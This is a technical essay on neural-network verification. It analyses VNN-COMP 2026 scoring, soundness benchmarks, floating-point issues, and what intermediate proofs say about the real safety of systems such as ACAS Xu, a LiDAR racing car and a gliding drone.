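PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List, n2v is a Python successor to NNV, and vibecheck is a new tool from Stony Brook University. Ladner and colleagues had no description of the two new ACAS Xu benchmarks, just as they had none for cruise control. The names suggest that isomorphic ACAS Xu compares networks that should behave alike and monotonic ACAS Xu tests whether an output always moves in the same direction as an input.

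α,β-CROWN settled all 488 instances. These benchmarks can therefore no longer show whether its next version proves more than this one, although they still separate other tools.

Adaptive cruise control and isomorphic ACAS Xu distinguish best between tools. On cruise control, the five tools settled 50, 49, 49, 39 and 19 instances, and on isomorphic ACAS Xu, the four tools settled 50, 40, 38 and 32. These scores are spread out enough that the developer of a mid-ranked tool could detect a modest improvement.

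Three tools tie for first on the original ACAS Xu benchmark, but the other tools' totals range from 184 down to 85. Three tools also tie for first on Cersyve, where the others differ by only a few proofs. Nine tools settle all 60 LinearizeNN instances, so the benchmark can no longer rank them.

On LSNC-ReLU, the benchmark of Lyapunov conditions for a drone, only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any properties. NNV and PyRAT proved none but still scored 11 and 10, about a tenth of the leaders' scores, for finding counterexamples, so their scores overstate their ability to prove the conditions. Monotonic ACAS Xu tests only the search for counterexamples, because all 50 of its properties are false.

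Adding proofs and violations together can also hide opposite strengths. On isomorphic ACAS Xu, PyRAT's total of 40 is close to vibecheck's 38, but PyRAT proved six more properties and found none of the four violations, while vibecheck found them all. An engineer who needs a guarantee might prefer PyRAT here, and one still debugging a controller might prefer vibecheck.

Running times can separate tools that tie on points. The ACAS Xu instance that took α,β-CROWN and vibecheck the longest took them 13 and 18 seconds. The same instance took PyRAT 13 seconds, NeuralSAT 43, and nnenum, which ran on a machine without a GPU, 67. All five earned 10 points. A time limit of 15 seconds instead of 116 would have separated them, but also made the result depend more on the hardware.

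### Proofs without a reference answer

When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's proof is wrong. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, every claimed proof counts as correct.

SobolBox's results show what this rule can miss. The tool, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, evaluates a network at points spread evenly over the input range, then searches from the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, without analysing the network's internals. If no violation is possible within the range of outputs it found, it reports that the property holds. Das describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

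SobolBox got full marks on LinearizeNN. It found the one counterexample and correctly reported that the other 59 properties hold, but it didn't prove any of them. Verifiers earn points for correct answers, so a score doesn't show whether a verifier's method guarantees that its answers are correct.

LinearizeNN suits this kind of search because its networks have only four inputs, but a violation can still be easy to miss. If the violating region is one hundredth as wide as the input range in each dimension, it fills one hundred-millionth of the input space, and a million random points would have about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. SobolBox improves these odds by searching for extreme outputs, but only if the outputs guide the search towards the violation. On an image-generation benchmark, SobolBox received two penalties and scored zero.

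An even simpler program, one that answered "proved" every time without analyzing the network, would have scored about 475 in the 2026 main track, more than SobolBox's 451 and just behind nnenum's 489. It would have got full marks on the four benchmarks, out of 24, that had no known violation. On LinearizeNN it would have earned 590 points and lost 150, for a benchmark score of 73.

One of those four benchmarks is ViT, a set of image classifiers on which ACT reported 200 proofs and the next best tool 123. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for every ViT instance. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT took less than 1.5 seconds per instance, while α,β-CROWN needed up to 71 seconds for the instances it could prove. The competition cannot check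 whether ACT's speed comes from a better method.

Because scores are scaled, ACT's result also lowered the other verifiers' scores on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 instead of 100, but its overall rank did not change.

Later tools sometimes correct earlier answers. In 2017, Reluplex reported that property 2 of ACAS Xu was violated on 35 of the 36 networks it tested and held on one. In the 2026 results, the property holds on two of those 36, and at least five tools proved each of the two. So one of the violations reported in 2017 was probably wrong, perhaps because of rounding, unless the two tests used slightly different input limits.

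### Hidden counterexamples and known answers

A benchmark designer can avoid depending on the tools by building instances whose answers are known. SoundnessBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced, does this by planting counterexamples in a network during training:

1. The designers pick a random input and give it a label. They then pick a second point within the allowed perturbation range and give it a different label. The second point is the counterexample.
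2. They train the network to output the second label at that point, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.
3. During training they repeatedly attack the network and teach it the correct label wherever an attack succeeds. Each correction tended to undo earlier ones, so they train on the attack points from several recent rounds together.

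The original version has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Any tool that reports a proof for an instance with a planted counterexample is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The designers also included instances without planted counterexamples, so that a tool can't do well by always answering "violated". They used the benchmark to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

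SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, starts from logic puzzles with 2 to 100 yes-or-no variables. Half have a solution and half don't, and which ones do is known when they are generated. Each puzzle becomes a network with one input per variable and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. The second rises above 0 if any input is not 0 or 1, which rules out fractional solutions. A counterexample to the property is a solution to the puzzle, so the property holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

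These are some of the 2026 results on the two benchmarks. SoundnessBench had 60 instances and SAT ReLU had 100.

| Tool | SoundnessBench: proofs + violations | Penalties | SAT ReLU: proofs + violations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 + 39 | 0 | 50 + 50 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 + 45 | 1 | 50 + 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 + 7 | 0 | 39 + 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 + 0 | 0 | 50 + 49 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 + 13 | 8 | 50 + 50 | 0 |
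| n2v | 0 + 14 | 0 | 0 + 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 + 0 | 0 | 31 + 34 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled more of SoundnessBench than vibecheck, 59 instances to 53, but its single penalty put it behind. SuperSimple's standard attack found no counterexamples, so Zhou and colleagues' training method does hide them from simple searches. It no longer hides them from the strongest tools, which weakens the test.

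A verifier can do well on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU and still have bugs that matter for control. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench uses only simple ReLU networks, as does SAT ReLU, so a mistake in how a tool handles sines, products or two networks at once would go unnoticed. Properties that include the motion of a plant depend on those operations. A benchmark for control could insert a known bad state into a certificate network or use a small plant whose behaviour is known exactly.

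The organisers say they will explore scoring tools against known answers. In the longer term, they would like every claimed proof to come with evidence that a separate program can check. For a ReLU network, this evidence could be a list of the cases into which the tool split the problem, each with a short calculation showing that the case contains no counterexample. Checking these calculations is much simpler than finding them, so the checker could be a small program with less room for bugs. SobolBox could not produce such evidence, because it has only evaluated individual points.

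### Borderline counterexamples

Checking a counterexample is easier than checking a proof, but rounding complicates it because two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the property's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the question, because a property can be true as written but false once its limits are relaxed. One tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both would be correct.

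In 2026 the input had to meet the property's conditions exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output. Suppose a property requires the warehouse robot to brake at 0.30 m/s² or more, and a tool submits an input as a counterexample:

| Braking rate in the reference run | Decision | Points for the counterexample | Effect on a tool that proved the property |
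|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2999 | valid | 10 | −150 |
| 0.30005 | valid with tolerance | 10 | none |
| 0.3002 | wrong | −150 | none |

In the middle row, both tools get full marks even though their answers contradict each other. The organisers accept this as a compromise because even the reference program only approximates exact arithmetic.

This probably explains an inconsistency in the cruise-control results. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, 34 with proofs and 16 with counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations, so each must have reported a violation for at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. An exactly valid counterexample would have penalised α,β-CROWN, and a wrong one would have penalised the tool that submitted it. No tool received a penalty on this benchmark, which leaves a counterexample within the tolerance. The instance-by-instance table omits this benchmark,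 so it doesn't show which property was involved.

The disagreement hardly matters for the ranking. It would matter more to an engineer, because a controller this close to its limit has almost no room for sensor or modelling errors. Requiring a small safety margin in the property would avoid such cases.

A fixed tolerance can also be too large for the quantity it applies to. In the one-state example with V(x) = x², V falls by only 0.000019 per step when V is 0.0001. A tool could submit that state as a counterexample to the claim that V falls, and the rule would accept it because 0.000019 is less than the tolerance of 0.0001. The rings in LSNC-ReLU reduce this problem by leaving out the area around the target. Rescaling V would also help.

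Closed-loop counterexamples need more care because rounding errors can build up over a simulation. CORA first looks for a violating run by ordinary simulation. It then repeats the run with reachability analysis from that one starting state and reports a violation only if the computed sets confirm it. JuliaReach does something similar. A violation confirmed this way is a proof, so it needs no tolerance.

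### Vibecheck and the ageing of benchmarks

Vibecheck came second in both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026, 3 per cent behind α,β-CROWN in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques such as bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with a fast branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It was first or tied for first on 15 of the 24 main benchmarks and received no penalties. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, finished eleventh.

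Benchmark designers may therefore have less time before their instances become too easy. Building a leading verifier used to take a research group years, and now two people with an AI model can do it in a summer. A coding model can also run the public benchmarks repeatedly while developing a verifier, so the verifier may end up fitted to them. Vibecheck's strong results on many different benchmarks suggest that such fitting doesn't fully explain its performance, but only instances created after the tool was finished could settle the question.

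NeuralSAT's rankings give a rough idea of how fast the competition is changing. It came second in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, and fourth in 2026, though both reports list the same version of its code. If that is correct, the unchanged tool lost one place to vibecheck and one because of its penalties.

The scaled scores can't show progress over time, because they would stay the same if every tool settled twice as many instances next year. The total number of settled instances isn't comparable between years either, because the benchmarks change. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026.

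Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. They also want to reduce how much teams tune their tools to individual benchmarks. A tracking benchmark would work only if the networks, properties, time limits and hardware stayed the same, and if the organisers published the number of proofs and violations, not only scaled scores. Rerunning an old verifier each year would show whether anything else had changed by accident.

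The current control benchmarks would be a poor starting point because α,β-CROWN has already solved every instance. ARCH-COMP's docking benchmark, with instances graded by starting speed, would leave more room for improvement.

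## What an intermediate proof says about the safety of the real system

The best verifiers now resolve every ACAS Xu instance in VNN-COMP, but aircraft guided by these networks can still collide. The proofs cover individual advisories and assume exact arithmetic and correct sensor readings. To use them as evidence that the aircraft is safe, an engineer also has to show that the sequence of advisories keeps the flight safe, that the model of the aircraft and its sensors is accurate, and that the onboard program computes what the verifier analysed.

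### From single advisories to a safe flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft never collide. To make the task easy for the system, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship turns as soon as the network advises it, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

Their program works backwards from collisions. It starts with every state in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It then computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system switches on. In the second case, it has found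 an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The program can then run the network on each grid point, so the size of the network hardly matters, but each additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

The first attempt usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed the runs without rounding. In one, the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. These values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

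Property 3 covers neither case, because it only forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is dead ahead and approaching. In the first collision above, doing nothing would have been the better advice.

Random testing would probably have missed the more surprising cases. Bak and Tran ran 300 million random simulations, and the ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of the resulting collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

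Bak and Tran obtained a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the controller with rounding, and the original controller may act differently between grid points. An engineer could also install the rounding on the aircraft, which usually slightly reduces performance. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the computed sets could close this gap.

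Sheikhi and Bak later turned the system into a benchmark with eight tests. The first varies only the intruder's starting position, and the last varies its position, speed and heading as well as the ownship's speed. They judged the last test to be out of reach for current tools and offered the others as intermediate goals. But when they simulated each test a million times with the aircraft at the same altitude, they found collisions in all eight, so all eight properties are false in this setting. The rates range from 4 to almost 6,000 collisions per million runs. The paper labels the rates both as percentages and as collisions per million, but only percentages make sense, because a million runs can't contain 0.2333 collisions. A designer can use these properties to test how well a tool finds counterexamples, but to get proofs would have to cut the starting sets down to regions where the system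 is safe.

Collisions in the simulations were also far more frequent when the intruder turned. The last test had 8 collisions per million with a straight-flying intruder and between 411 and 599 with one that turned steadily.

Teuber and colleagues used envelope proofs about single advisories to show that two VerticalCAS networks avoid collisions, but only with an intruder in level flight. When they searched less exhaustively among climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for both networks.

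### From the model to a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2020) verified controllers for a small autonomous racing car and then drove the car. It travels at up to about 2.4 metres per second through a hallway with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along up to 1,081 laser rays. The network reads these distances and sets the steering angle ten times a second.

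The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. The verifier, Verisig, split the range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and used smaller ones if the proof failed.

A full LiDAR scan of 1,081 rays was far too large for Verisig, so the team trained networks that read 21, 41 or 61 rays. Verisig verified 10 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. It verified one of the two networks with 41 rays, except for 2 of its 100 pieces, and neither of the two with 61. Verisig spent only about a tenth of the verification time on the network. It spent the rest on the car's motion and the LiDAR model, where a slight uncertainty in heading can make it unclear which of two walls a ray hits.

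The team then tested each of the 12 smaller networks on the car, ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table groups the networks by how finely Verisig had to split the starting range.

| Pieces needed for the proof | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
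| 0.2 cm | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. The verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs with covered surfaces, so the model was fairly accurate under those conditions. But the two unverified networks did at least as well, so these runs don't show that verification identified the better controllers. The real test was also more lenient than the verified property, because it counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit a wall.

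In the ordinary hallway, the verified networks' results ranged from 0 to 9 safe runs out of 10. The main cause was the LiDAR model's assumption that every ray measures the wall correctly. When a surface reflects a ray away, the real sensor reports that nothing is there. The width of the pieces seems to predict these results better than the verdict does, perhaps because a network that needs small pieces reacts more sharply to changes in its input. Training could also explain the difference, since six of the seven networks in the first row were trained with a newer method, and the seventh was safe in only 2 of its 10 runs.

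The team reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. Four of the verified networks were then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs, and they ranked in the same order as in the real hallway. A property that allowed for five missing rays would therefore have been false for all four, and a simulation could have shown this before anyone drove the car. Fixing the problem would have been harder, because the team couldn't train a network that tolerated these faults.

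### From real numbers to running code

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds its results. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example. The activation function SoftSign,

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|),

never decreases as x grows. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, f(15) is 0.9375, and for an input about 0.000003 larger the result is 0.93749994. The claim that f never decreases is therefore true of the formula and false of the program.

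Rounding errors depend on the order of operations, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that an ONNX file doesn't specify this order. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

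One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test whether existing software verifiers can do this. It consists of 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a property that is true (450 cases) or false (462). For most of them, the team determined the answer from how it built the program or by trying every possible input. The team gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong on 3 per cent and inconclusive on the rest.

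CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Of the 225 wrong answers from all eight tools, 215 were false alarms and 10 were false proofs. Results were best on single layers, where the average tool settled 42 per cent correctly. The larger programs included three controllers from VNN-COMP, with 296 properties between them. CBMC settled 80 of these, and no other tool settled any.

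For 206 of the 208 VNN-COMP properties known to be false, the competition's counterexamples still worked in the C code. For the other two, none of the counterexamples worked, so the C programs may satisfy properties that the original networks violate.

It is hard to say how much rounding matters for a controller, because the best measurements are for image classifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for rounding errors that invalidate proofs that a classifier gives the same answer for all similar images. For three ordinarily trained classifiers, the proofs failed only for differences between images that were far too small to matter in practice.

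Murray then modified one network by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic, so the exact-arithmetic check could not detect the change. The network's accuracy barely changed and 9,549 test images still passed the check, but for 24 of them the network now gave a different answer on a similar image. Murray also provides a check that is sound for floating-point arithmetic, and it rejects such cases.

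For an ordinary controller, rounding is probably a much smaller problem than sensor errors. In the racing car, even rays that were not reflected could be 5 centimetres off. Rounding matters more if the property has almost no margin or if someone may have tampered with the network.

### Choosing properties for a gliding drone

A designer with a new controller has no list of standard properties to verify. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues faced this problem in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) with a simulated centimetre-scale drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a straight line downwards at 45 degrees. Its controller is a network with 11 hidden neurons that acts every half second and imitates a conventional controller.

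The full property is that, from any starting state, the drone is always within some small distance y* of the line after a certain time. No available tool could handle this. Marabou can't represent the drone's motion, and CORA can't analyse unlimited time. Kessler and colleagues therefore wrote five properties of the network alone and one of the loop. The first four network properties look like this:

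1. If the drone is more than y* above the line, the network makes it pitch down.
2. If the drone is more than y* below the line, the network makes it pitch up.
3. If the drone is within y* of the line and at a moderate angle, the network's output is moderate.
4. If the drone is within y* above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the network makes it pitch up.

The fifth says that small changes to the inputs around each training example change the output only slightly.

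The team trained one network in the ordinary way and another on worst-case disturbances of the training data. They also tested networks trained with DL2 and Gödel logic, two methods that turn a logical property into a training penalty. For properties 1 and 2, the table gives the smallest y* for which the property holds, so lower is better.

| Property | Ordinary | Worst-case disturbances | DL2 | Gödel logic |
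|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | fails for every y* | fails for every y* | not reported | not reported |
| 4 | holds for every y* | holds for every y* | holds for every y* | holds for every y* |

Training made a clear difference only to property 1. Even there, the two logic-based methods reached a y* of 30 and 27 against a target of 2. The drone's horizontal position ranges only from 0.48 to 41.7 in the same units, so a proof at a y* of 42 gives almost no information about how it flies. Kessler and colleagues describe the proved region as "so wide as to be useless in real applications". Property 4 can't distinguish between the networks. Worst-case training raised the pass rate among training examples from 17 to 24 per cent on the strictest version of property 5 that Marabou could finish for both of the first two networks.

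The loop property requires the drone to be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved it for the network trained on worst-case disturbances but not for the ordinary one. This result is much more useful than a y* of 30, although the better network may just have learned to imitate the original controller more closely. The proof required simplifying the equations of motion and dividing the starting set, and some runs still took over eight hours. Only the starting height varied. The other five states were fixed at single values because the computed sets grew too large whenever more than one state varied.

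### Whether provable properties are the right ones

Bak and Tran complain that most work on ACAS Xu concerns single evaluations "rather than the main point of the system—collision avoidance". A broader objection is that researchers choose properties their tools can nearly prove and then spend years proving them faster, while the question that matters to engineers stays open. Verifiers now take seconds on ACAS Xu properties that once took hours, but Bak and Tran found the collisions by running the networks on a grid, not through this progress. An engineer also learns very little from proofs of the drone's properties 2 and 4.

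The usual reply is that partial proofs find faults, show where a controller is safe to use and direct work on tools.

The cases support the first of these claims best. The counterexample to ACAS Xu's property 8 led to retraining, and the attempted proof for the whole loop exposed collisions that simulation had missed. Verification also exposed the weakness of Teuber and colleagues' airship controller in unlikely gusts. Except for property 8, though, the properties that revealed these faults were logically linked to the full property.

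A proof can limit where a controller is used only if the machine can detect when it is within that limit. An aircraft measures its own speed, so an operator could enforce Bak and Tran's limit of 1,000 feet per second. But that is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof allows little practical use. The racing car cannot reliably detect whether the next wall will reflect its laser. Teuber and colleagues' approach is more practical because it lists every region in which a network breaks its envelope, so an engineer can retrain the network for those regions or switch to a fallback controller in them.

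There is also good evidence that benchmarks influence tools. Manino and colleagues ran past versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 and found that wrong answers fell from 295 to zero after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench, which had exposed an unnoticed bug in the tool's k-induction. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong.

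A benchmark may still direct work to the wrong place. In the racing-car study, analysing the network instantly would have saved only about a tenth of the time. Closed-loop verification of small controllers therefore needs other improvements more than it needs faster verification of single networks. CLIPPER's results on the ARCH-COMP suite support the same conclusion, since most of the looseness there came from the plant.

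The objection is strongest against properties like ACAS Xu's property 3, which has no proved connection to safety and is already easy for the leading tools to prove. It is much weaker against a small closed-loop property, because a counterexample is a real failure of the modelled system. Single-evaluation properties can be just as valuable, but only if someone connects them to the closed loop, as Teuber and colleagues did.

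### What to publish with each property

A benchmark should say how each intermediate property relates to the full one, and what remains unproved even if a tool proves it. For the cases above, the entries could look like this:

| Property | Relation to the full property | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 3 | no logical link | anything about how the aircraft move |
| ACAS Xu loop with rounding, ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | weaker for the controller with rounding, no link for the original | safety between checks, with a turning intruder, or with sensor noise or delay |
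| VerticalCAS envelope property, level flight | implies safety from states in the invariant | "clear of conflict" advice and intruders that climb or descend |
| Racing car clear of the walls for 7 s | weaker | longer drives, other hallways and reflected rays |
| Drone property 1 | no logical link | that pitching down brings the drone back to the line |
| Drone near the line after 20 s | weaker | other starting speeds and angles, later times, turbulence and the simplified equations |

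Cordeiro and colleagues suggest dividing the safety argument for a network inside a larger program into three steps. The first proves the property of the network itself. The second shows that the property keeps its intended meaning when the program converts its measurements into the network's inputs and the network's outputs into actions. The third shows that the complete program is then safe. A benchmark could publish all three steps and mark those already proved. The conversion step is easy to overlook. The drone team, for example, had to add extra layers to the network because CORA doesn't support rescaled inputs.

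Each unproved assumption should come with whatever evidence exists for it. Ivanov and colleagues measured their LiDAR and found that more than 90 per cent of unreflected rays came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. For reflected rays, the entry could have given the simulated results with five rays missing. It should also name the program that runs the network, its version, the hardware and the number format, since a proof about the ONNX file may not hold for every way of running it.
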